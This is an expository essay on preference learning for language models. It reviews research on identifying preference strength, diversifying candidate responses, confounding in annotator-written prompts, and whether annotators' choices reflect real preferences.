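Chidambaram and colleagues rely on an earlier economics theorem showing that such choices identify the full distribution of tastes. The theorem requires that each person's values are a weighted sum of known features, that people choose according to the logistic formula, and that the options vary enough. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* describes a related result from 2026. MIT researchers proved that two-way comparisons cannot show whether people who like one option also tend to like another, although rankings of three options can.

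Some developers may therefore already have the information they need. OpenAI, for example, split the InstructGPT contractors' rankings into pairs for training, but a different estimator could have used the full rankings.

### How much better, and what people would pay

Comparisons can be insufficient even when they all come from one person with firm and consistent views. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove this for ordinal feedback, which records only which response is better. Suppose one language model answers a medical question better, another writes a better birthday poem, and they are otherwise identical. Two developers agree about both comparisons, but one cares more about medicine and the other more about poems. Their datasets are the same, so any algorithm selects the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them.

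In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, while its rival improves two other answers by 0.2 units each. The rival wins two of the three comparisons, although the medical correction is worth 250 times as much as its two improvements together. Whitfill and Slocum also found such trade-offs in training. When they followed 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimization, performance on 27% got worse while the average improved.

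Choice frequencies show how easily people recognise the better answer, which isn't the same as how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and nearly everyone would choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice, though the second difference matters more. A defender of the Bradley–Terry model therefore can't establish that frequencies reveal strength just by pointing out that larger gaps produce more wins. Whitfill and Slocum also object that strengths in their own data don't follow a logistic distribution. This objection is weaker, because the model restricts how people choose within a given pair and not how the gaps vary across pairs.

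Their alternative is cardinal feedback, which also says how much better a response is. Annotators pick the better response and then state the most they would pay to receive it instead of the worse one. Training fits scores *r* whose differences match the stated amounts *w*:

$$\text{minimise}\quad\sum\big(r_{\text{better}}-r_{\text{worse}}-w\big)^2$$

Five annotators made more than 25,000 such judgments and reported informally that stating an amount added about 6–10% to the time each comparison took. One preferred a useful answer about data structures to a response containing only a spreadsheet error message by 6.34. Another preferred the better of two accurate answers about the nuclear family by 0.13.

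A model trained on the amounts predicted the amounts in held-out comparisons with 55.92% lower mean squared error than one trained on choices alone. This shows that the amounts are not just noise, but the other tests are more informative because a model trained on amounts has an obvious advantage at predicting them.

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the model the annotator prefers overall | 83.29% | 90.27% |
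| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.80% | 5.9% |

The first row is the strongest evidence. Annotators judged three prompts separately and then said which of two models they preferred overall, so the results could be checked against a direct answer. The two training methods disagreed in 48 of the 401 cases, and the method using amounts was right in 92% of those. However, Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results, which may exaggerate the gain.

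The remaining rows fit the theory, since the model trained on amounts does better on important differences and worse on style, but they are less certain. Raising the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model from 0.1 to 0.25 lowered both methods' scores on the second test from about 51% to 34%, far more than the difference between the methods. The advantage on comparisons weighted by amount remained after that change.

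All of this depends on what the stated amounts mean. Nobody paid the amounts they stated, and people can easily name a large sum when they don't have to pay it. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of economic experiments as evidence that stated and real payments do not differ much. If people doubled every amount, the result would not change, because the researchers rescale each person's answers by their spread. If people exaggerated only for medical answers, the trade-off between medicine and style would be wrong, and nobody could tell from the data. Annotators are also pricing an answer to someone else's question, so they have to imagine how much a medical error would harm that person.

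The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so a $5 improvement is worth five times as much as a $1 improvement. This is reasonable for one person and small sums, but harder to defend across people, because a rich annotator may offer more than a poor one for an improvement that matters equally to both. Rescaling removes that difference, but it also removes any real difference in how much they care overall. Whitfill and Slocum avoid the issue in theory by treating the goal as a single developer's preference, but they pooled judgments from five people, who agreed about 67% of the time on a small test set. Some of the judgments also used a reference improvement as the unit instead of money.

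Developers can look for signs of preference strength that are easier to collect. Many labelling forms already ask whether a response is slightly or much better, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats those grades as ordered categories without assuming equal steps between them. Its models predict the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. But ordered grades don't show whether one large improvement is worth five small ones.

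Response time contains more information if people decide by accumulating evidence until they reach a threshold. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that this theory, known as the drift-diffusion model, reduces to the ordinary logistic formula when the times are missing. With the times, and with choices coded as +1 or −1,

$$\text{value gap}\;\propto\;\frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average response time}}$$

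Utility gaps of 5 and 10 between two options both produce near-unanimous choices, but people decide in half the time when the gap is 10. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this relationship to adapt a reward model to new kinds of people, and proves that choices alone are not always enough to do so. However, decision time also depends on reading time and on how visible the difference is. An annotator may spot a spelling mistake at once but need a minute to find a dangerous dose, so treating fast answers as strong preferences could give the spelling mistake more weight.

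### Separating goals from mistakes

Repeated questions, third options and stated amounts all add behaviour to the record. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone is never enough to determine what a person wants. They model a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what the person values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*).

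For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who keeps choosing accurate answers may value accuracy and choose well. They may also value falsehood and always choose the opposite of what they want, or value nothing and choose out of habit. Watching them in more situations doesn't show which explanation is right, since each can be extended to fit whatever they do.

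Scientists usually reject such odd explanations because they are needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here, measuring complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the person. Reversing both the goals and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged:

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)$$

The reversed description needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. Some absurd descriptions are probably simpler than the truth. "This person wants to do exactly what they do" doesn't have to account for forgetfulness or bias, while a realistic description has to specify every bias and its strength. This last claim is plausible, but it can't be proved because nobody has a precise definition of a realistic description.

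They conclude that researchers need *normative assumptions*, their term for beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Almost everyone would call this a bias rather than a preference, but that judgment doesn't come from the amounts themselves. The experiment is also a reason for caution when asking annotators for amounts.

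This argument supports neither side in the dispute over data collection, because no design can remove the need for such assumptions. The Bradley–Terry model already contains one, that people usually choose the option they value more. A flexible model and a large amount of data can't replace these assumptions, though Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal ones, combined with plenty of data, will be enough.

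### When assumptions or bounds are enough

Modellers can accept all these results and still doubt that they need new data, because an impossibility theorem shows only that a method fails for some possible population, which may not resemble the real one. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that standard training ranks responses by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. That condition may nearly hold for two polite answers to a cooking question, but it fails in the Pell Grant example, where the hidden variation is concentrated on one response.

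Other assumptions can restore identification when people's preferences differ. *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) assumes that a population has only a few distinct preferences and that people sometimes make errors. Its method looks for a small set of preferences that leaves few choices unexplained. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) assumes that a handful of hidden features describes every item and that each person's taste varies smoothly with those features. One person's choices then help predict another's, so the method can estimate individual rankings, with margins of error, from relatively few comparisons per person.

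Fan and colleagues say that such learning is generally infeasible without structure of this kind. Their method also requires the developer to know which person made each choice and to select the pairs at random. The modelling solution therefore still depends on how the data are collected, though keeping an anonymous code for each annotator takes almost no effort.

A developer can also accept that the data are consistent with a range of answers and check whether every answer in that range supports the same decision. Economists call this partial identification. *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011) applies it to the distribution of people's rankings, which choice data narrow down but do not determine.

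The same reasoning works for average value. Suppose that everyone picks the answer they value more, and that nobody in the minority feels more than *k* times as strongly as anyone in the majority. If a share *s* of people choose an answer, it must have the higher average value whenever

$$s>\frac{k}{k+1}$$

If *k* is 5, an answer that wins more than 83% of comparisons is better on average, and a developer who only wants to know which answer is better doesn't need to ask how strong the preferences are. At 73%, the comparisons don't settle which answer is better, because the minority could care enough to reverse the result. The value of *k* has to come from outside the comparisons, and it depends heavily on the subject. Five may be higher than necessary for the tone of a birthday message. But if one answer could cause a medical error that matters 500 times as much to those it harms as a nicer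 style does to everyone else, the required share is 99.8%. Few answers will win by that much, so a developer has to ask people how much the difference matters or find out who would be harmed.

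## Missing alternatives and confounded prompts

Developers can learn how much a difference between responses matters to people only by showing them responses that differ in that way. When someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, for example, some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the language model writes four secular answers, annotators can say which is the warmest or clearest, but their choices can't show that someone would have preferred a religious answer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), who give this example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, argue that most preference datasets have gaps of this kind.

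When people write their own prompts, as the medical experts did in an earlier example, few others judge the answers to those prompts, which leaves another gap. Better estimators can partly make up for rare comparisons, but it is less clear what they can do about missing ones.

### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They looked mainly at two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which emphasise autonomy, tolerance and taking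 part in decisions.

Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel tips or a wedding toast, with four answers to each. The researchers picked three by hand, one from each end of a dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, where most of the researchers work. Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer 0. In every country, participants' average scores were spread widely around 0.5.

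The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to judge which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. But 59% of people leaned further towards traditional values, survival values or both than any of the models did.

The 41% figure leaves out every choice of the default answer, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so that side often had two of the four options. But this removes many of the choices that agree with the models. Suppose someone judges ten prompts on one dimension, picks the default answer six times,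 and splits the other four choices evenly between the two ends. This person scores 0.5 in the main analysis, but would score 0.8 if the six default answers counted as 1.

When the researchers included these choices, scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people in each country still leaned towards survival values, and scores on the traditional dimension remained balanced. The 41% is therefore probably an underestimate of how many people the models suit, but a mismatch remains. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi, so the mismatch also depends on the language. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

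Preference training may be one reason the answers are so similar. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that standard training exaggerates majority preferences, in effect raising their odds to the 10th or 100th power. If 60% of people prefer a secular answer and 40% a religious one, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Raised to the 10th power, they become about 58 to 1, so a model that initially wrote both equally often would give the secular answer 98% of the time. If developers then use this model to write the candidate responses for their next dataset, annotators will rarely see a religious answer, and the new data will contain little evidence that some people prefer one.

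### Asking for answers that differ

Developers usually get candidate responses by sampling repeatedly from a model. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers per prompt this way, at least one expressed traditional values for only 15% of prompts, and at least one expressed survival values for 30%, averaged across models. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and a developer would need about 23 answers per prompt to include a traditional one 60% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

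The researchers instead asked one model to write all four answers together and told it to make them "represent diverse values". They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values rose from 30% to 53%, though the instruction named neither. When a user said they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, GPT-4o's four ordinary answers all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When asked for diverse values, it also suggested spending five minutes on the task. Active elicitation cannot select such a suggestion unless a model has written it.

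To test whether the added variety helps training, Zhang and colleagues took the prompts in PRISM and paired them with three sets of candidate responses. One set came from repeated sampling of Llama-3.3-70B, one was PRISM's original set from 21 models, and one came from asking Llama for diverse answers. A GPT-4o judge then played an annotator who always favours one value, such as tradition. The researchers tried four ways of teaching a model this preference:

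- **Prompt steering** shows the model ten examples of chosen answers.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains it to imitate the chosen answers.
- **Direct preference optimization** trains it on chosen and rejected answers.
- **Group relative policy optimization**, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write new answers and rewards those that the judge prefers to answers in the dataset.

The table shows how often the judge rated the resulting 8-billion-parameter model as expressing the value better than the original model. A score of 50% means that training made no difference.

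| Value and method | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models (PRISM) | One model, diverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional: prompt steering | 49.0% | 51.1% | 52.5% |
| Traditional: supervised fine-tuning | 49.5% | 56.3% | 69.6% |
| Traditional: direct preference optimization | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Traditional: group relative policy optimization | 51.2% | 58.3% | 82.7% |
| Survival: prompt steering | 40.1% | 49.4% | 42.8% |
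| Survival: supervised fine-tuning | 46.9% | 61.4% | 73.9% |
| Survival: direct preference optimization | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Survival: group relative policy optimization | 49.2% | 65.0% | 79.6% |

Across four values, four methods and two model sizes, the diverse answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases. PRISM's answers did better in the remaining case, prompt steering towards survival values. Asking one model for varied answers was thus more useful than sampling 21 models independently. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes PRISM as assuming that diverse users and models will produce diverse preferences and responses. These results count against the assumption about models.

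Zhang and colleagues conclude that the four methods fail on ordinary candidate sets. That conclusion is fair for a single model, but the PRISM results of 56% to 65% look more like weak learning than none. When the judge saw no difference between the best candidates, the researchers picked the winner arbitrarily, so many of the labels were noise. Dropping those prompts would have left fewer but cleaner comparisons, from which an estimator might have learned more. If the 15% coverage also held for PRISM's prompts, about 800 of the 5,463 training prompts would still have included a traditional answer.

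The reinforcement learning results also need some care. Runs with ordinary candidates often needed a stronger penalty on drift to stop the model from collapsing into refusals, which held those models closer to their starting point. The penalty does not explain all of the differences in results, since the two single-model runs on traditional values used the same penalty but reached 51.2% and 82.7%.

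### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. For the first prompt in a conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately diverse answers and one default answer. After that, all four answers were diverse. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

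The dataset also contains information that many earlier ones lack. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to learn individual tastes. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing.

Movva and colleagues, in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, show how modelling can build on such data. Their method finds the features that vary between responses, which determine what preferences the dataset can measure, then estimates which of those features people prefer. On the Community Alignment dataset, they predicted choices better by giving each annotator separate weights for subjective features. The method can't learn these weights for a feature that never varies between responses.

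In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) independently tested Community Alignment by training models on its data from India and from Brazil, then comparing the models' answers with each country's profile in a separate survey of values. The fit improved moderately for India but not for Brazil. They had more success with their own dataset, for which language models turned answers from a large international survey into pairs of contrasting responses. Training on it reduced the error by 16% to 28% in five countries.

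By measuring differences between countries, this comparison somewhat favours the survey-based data. Zhang and colleagues had found little difference between countries on everyday prompts but a great deal within each one. Agarwal and colleagues also found that, even with their dataset, the models for different countries retained only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles after direct preference optimization, and 30% after supervised fine-tuning. Diverse candidate responses are therefore necessary but not sufficient, and the training method also affects how much of the diversity the models retain.

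### When people write their own prompts

Even a varied set of answers can mislead if different people see different parts of it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse this problem with *potential outcomes*, a framework that statisticians use to study cause and effect. A patient has one potential outcome with a drug and another without it, and a researcher can observe only one of them. Similarly, an annotator has a potential choice for every prompt and pair of responses, including those they never see. *L*(*x*; *y*, *y′*) denotes that choice, and it equals 1 if the person would pick response *y* over *y′* after prompt *x*.

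The developer wants the average choice if everyone judged the pair. The dataset contains only the choices of those who did judge it. The two averages are equal,

$$E[L(x;y,y')]=E[L\mid X=x,\,Y=y,\,Y'=y'],$$

under three conditions. The recorded choice must be the one the person would make when shown that prompt and pair, there must be no confounding, and there must be overlap, at least between combinations of features.

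Suppose one in ten users is a doctor. When a prompt asks how two drugs interact, 90% of doctors prefer a technical answer, but 30% of other users do. If everyone judged the answers, the technical one would win 36% of the time. But suppose each user judges only the answers to their own prompts, and doctors write 60% of the prompts about drug interactions. The technical answer then wins 66% of the recorded comparisons, and a reward model trained on them learns to favor it even though most users prefer the other answer.

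If the dataset records who is a doctor, an analyst can correct this by poststratification. How well that works depends on how many other people asked about drug interactions.

| Comparisons by non-doctors, out of 1,000 | Recorded share for the technical answer | Corrected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 66% | 36% | 2 points |
| 10 | 89% | 36% | 13 points |
| 0 | 90% | None | None |

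With ten non-doctors, the correction is right on average but very imprecise, and more data of the same kind would improve it. With no non-doctors, a million more comparisons by doctors would only make the estimate of the 90% more exact. Frauen and colleagues call the first an estimation problem and the second an identification problem. If the dataset doesn't record who is a doctor, even 400 comparisons by non-doctors don't help, because the analyst can't tell which ones they are.

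If prompts were assigned at random, doctors would judge about a tenth of the answers on every subject, so the recorded average would be right even if the dataset did not show which judges were doctors.

### Two qualities that usually go together

Overlap can also be weak between features of the responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored for several qualities. They simulated annotators whose preferences depended one-quarter on truthfulness and three-quarters on following instructions. They built training sets of 15,000 comparisons, each with a different degree of correlation between the two qualities. The reward model received the texts and the choices, but not the scores.

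If one response is both more truthful and better at following instructions, its victory doesn't show which quality counted for more. Only pairs in which the qualities conflict can do that. If the differences in scores follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

The researchers tested each reward model on new pairs like those in its training set, and then on pairs in which the two qualities always conflicted.

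| Correlation in training | Expected share of conflicting pairs | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on conflicting pairs fell from 64.5% to 57.8%; guessing would give 50%. A developer who tested only on similar pairs would have seen a drop of less than two points and might have concluded nothing was wrong. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so a developer who used it unaltered could expect a problem close to the one in the third row.

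Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that identification is still possible in this case. Some conflicting pairs remain even at a correlation of 0.9, so unlimited data would reveal how much each quality counts, though no amount would be enough if the correlation were perfect. By the formula, a developer facing a correlation of 0.9 would need about 3.5 times as many comparisons to get as many conflicting pairs as uncorrelated data provide. It would usually be cheaper to commission responses in which the qualities conflict.

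### How far better models can help

The second experiment is the more direct test of modelling against data collection. It uses Anthropic's dataset, in which one part contains judgments of helpfulness and the other judgments of harmlessness. The prompts in the two parts also differ, since people testing for harm tried to provoke bad answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added simulated judgments of each part by the other standard, which let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often the type of prompt matched the annotator's goal, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, where the goal determines the type.

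They trained three reward models on 30,000 comparisons at each level. All three knew the annotator's goal but not the type of prompt.

- The **plain model** takes the goal as one more input alongside the text.
- The **multihead model** first builds a shared internal summary of the text, then uses a separate component to score it for each goal. This discourages it from reading the same text differently depending on the goal.
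- The **adversarial model** adds a network that tries to guess the goal from that summary. Training penalises the main model when the guess succeeds, so it learns to remove clues about the type of prompt and keep the features that affect people's choices.

The table shows accuracy on mismatched cases, such as judging the helpfulness of an answer to a prompt written to provoke harm.

| Prompts that match the annotator's goal | Plain | Multihead | Adversarial |
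|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Better modelling helped when some mismatched cases remained in the training data. The adversarial model with 80% matching prompts scored 61.3%, against 60.0% for the plain model with fully randomised prompts. A developer who already has such data could reasonably try the adversarial model before paying for a new dataset. Combining the adversarial model with randomised data gave the best result.

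At 100% confounding, all three models scored below 55% on mismatched cases, and the adversarial model, which had been the best at every other level, became the worst. On matched cases, however, it scored 68.4%, its highest result at any level. An ordinary test on held-out data would therefore have favoured the adversarial model trained on the most confounded data, even though that combination performed worst on mismatched cases.

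Better models can thus make better use of weak overlap but cannot replace missing overlap. If the relevant comparisons are rare, a developer can use a better model, give those comparisons more weight or collect more data of the same kind. If there are none, the developer needs either different data or an assumption that the existing data cannot test, such as that people judge helpfulness in the same way for every type of prompt. Such assumptions may still be reasonable. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also note that their conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and that data from several settings can sometimes identify preferences under weaker conditions.

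The experiment made the task easier for the models by giving them each annotator's goal, which real datasets rarely record. The researchers suggest asking annotators for their reasons, which might reveal their goals and help separate features that usually occur together. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a way to use such reasons. If someone prefers a robot's path "because it avoids collisions", the method splits the path's score into a part related to that reason and a remainder, and trains the first part to explain the choice. This can help even if the safer path was also shorter, as long as people know and report their real reasons.

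### What the redesigned data may still miss

The evidence for deliberately diverse answers comes mostly from two dimensions that Zhang and colleagues chose in advance. The choice has some support from an earlier study, where these dimensions stood out when about 200 people in each country could describe the answers they wanted in their own words. The researchers acknowledge that success on these two dimensions does not show that the new method captures other differences, although failure by ordinary datasets on such broad dimensions is good evidence of a serious gap. For instance, an instruction to vary values may do little to capture a preference about technical detail.

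Asking a model for variety also limits the options to what that model can generate. Even with the instruction, almost half of the candidate sets contained no survival-oriented answer. Some of the variety also looks artificial. One of Llama's answers to the user who was procrastinating began "As someone who values productivity". People may reject such an answer because it sounds odd, whatever they think of productivity. *CommunityBench* (2026) avoids this by taking its options from comments people wrote on Reddit. It chooses comments that differ in popularity and emotional tone, and rejects any that are too similar. These options are more natural, but they include only what Reddit users chose to write.

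Four very different answers can also make it harder to tell why someone chose one of them. If the traditional answer is also the longest, someone who chooses it might prefer tradition or might prefer longer answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend pairs that differ in a single feature, which would distinguish these explanations. To create such pairs, the developer must decide which features to test and needs a model that can change one feature without changing the rest. Developers can therefore choose broad variety, which can reveal unexpected preferences, or controlled variety, which makes it easier to tell why people chose an answer.

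Assigning prompts removes the confounding that arises when people write their own, but annotators must then judge answers to questions they may never have had. Zhang and colleagues note that their survey participants might have used different criteria for prompts of their own. Someone who has never needed to know how two drugs interact may prefer whichever answer is easier to read.

Community Alignment includes both assigned prompts and prompts annotators wrote themselves, which lets researchers compare how the same person judges each kind. But the two kinds cover different subjects. Llama drafted the 1,146 assigned prompts under instructions to avoid politics, health and human rights, among other topics. Annotators were free to raise politics and religion in their own prompts. Comparisons on the most contested subjects therefore come mainly from the prompts annotators wrote, where confounding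 is most likely.

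## Whether the answers record a preference

When developers assign prompts to annotators, many have to judge answers to questions they have never thought about. They may have no opinion, but they still have to choose. If an annotator chooses differently the next week, developers usually treat the change as noise around a preference, that more data or a better noise model can handle. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that sometimes the annotator had no preference, so no estimator can recover one. Political scientists and psychologists have debated the same problem since the 1960s.

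### Opinions that change between interviews

In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same people had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. People's first answers were as good a predictor of their third answers as their second answers were. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answers would have been the better predictor. Converse concluded that some people held firm views and most of the rest answered at random. Researchers call these random answers *non-attitudes* because the people giving them have no opinion on the question.

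Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, instead modeled people as having stable views that they report inconsistently because the questions and answer categories are vague. Achen calculated that this vagueness explained nearly all the inconsistency in the earlier data.

Either explanation can produce Converse's figure of 13 in 20. The table shows how often people would give the same answer again to a yes-or-no question that divides opinion evenly.

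| Explanation | Same answer twice | Three times | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% have firm views and 70% guess | 65% | 47.5% | 38.8% |
| Everyone has a view and reports it 77% of the time | 65% | 47.5% | 36.1% |

Three interviews aren't enough to distinguish these populations, and a fourth would show a difference of less than three percentage points. But Converse had other evidence that people who had raised an issue themselves gave much more stable answers to the questions about it, which is hard to explain if the wording alone made answers unstable. Zaller and Feldman (1992) later proposed that people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind.

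In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) reject both older explanations. They asked people the same two-way question twice within one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer. Respondents had no time to learn anything new. None of the 9,472 people whom other researchers had surveyed with this design mentioned noticing the repeat. Improving the wording of four questions from a national election survey made no clear difference. Jenke and King conclude that people's choices are partly random even when they have a real preference and the question is clear.

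This conclusion fits the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes some randomness in every choice. But a rate of 23% could also arise if 46% of people guessed and the rest never changed their answers. Jenke and King discount that possibility because decades of research show that ordinary people have real preferences on major political issues. That research is weaker evidence that annotators have real preferences between chatbot greetings.

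OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors disagreed with each other on 27% of choices. If they changed 23% of their own choices when asked again, only 4 percentage points of that disagreement would reflect lasting differences between them.

### Preferences that depend on the question

People can also give stable answers that contradict each other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, had 261 male undergraduates choose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet separately. They repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, using pairs like this one:

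| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

Gamblers chose the safer bet and the long shot about equally often, but 88% asked a higher price for the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually too little, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point.

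Repeating the questions would not have revealed the problem. In a recorded interview, Lichtenstein questioned a student who had chosen the safer of two bets all three times. The student had offered 400 points for the safer bet each time, but 500, 650 and 550 for the riskier one.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings in 1979. They tested 13 objections, including the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists, and still found the reversals. Later economists eliminated the reversals, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions annotators seldom work under.

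In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic reviewed two decades of this research and concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering. In one study, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that saved each life more cheaply. Other participants saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives.

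These results raise a concern about asking annotators how much they would pay for a better response. In another study, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer, probably because computers have familiar prices. An annotator might similarly find it easier to price working code than a tactful reply to someone grieving.

### One word with several meanings

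Annotators can also differ because they interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Suppose a user writes that their father has died, and one response lists the legal steps to take while the other offers comfort. The first annotator would consistently choose the legal steps, and the second would consistently choose the comfort. Psychologists call this *measurement non-invariance*, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people.

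A developer can check whether annotators interpret "helpful" differently by asking them which response is more informative and which is more comforting. If two annotators disagree about which response is more helpful but agree on both of these questions, they see the responses alike and differ over what "helpful" covers. They might still differ in their values, since someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative may also think that information matters most. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they reached their judgments and checking whether some items work differently for different groups.

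### Tests for four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, genuine preferences, and measurement artifacts, which come from problems with the task, such as a misread response. Their method for telling these apart is to repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the responses, or ask about related items. Someone with a genuine preference should answer consistently. A change on an exact repeat suggests a non-attitude, and a change after rewording suggests a constructed preference. None of these tests can detect that annotators interpret "helpful" differently from one another if each annotator is consistent.

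Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) created PluriHarms by having 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues searched each dataset for pairs of similar items and counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's scores for the two items differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

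Both figures probably include some reasonable differences in scoring. Almost all the inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of the 136 also had identical responses, and scoring two different responses differently is not inconsistent. In a much larger set of PRISM pairs, the rate rose to about 54% and hardly depended on how similar the prompts were. People in PRISM score several models' answers to one prompt, so many of those pairs may contain different answers.

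Only seven pairs of PluriHarms prompts met the similarity threshold, even though it was lower than the one for PRISM (0.7 compared with 0.9). Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in four of those pairs differed in how harmful they were. This is unsurprising, because Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful.

The remaining three pairs are a better test. A person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version. The average score fell from 80 to 65 between these two versions, so the rewording shifted scores in a consistent direction. For a pair about finding weaknesses in software, individual scores changed almost as often, but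 the averages were 48 and 49.

To rule out differences in content, Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which one person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt.

| Kind of answer | Cases | Example, with one person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
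| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 |
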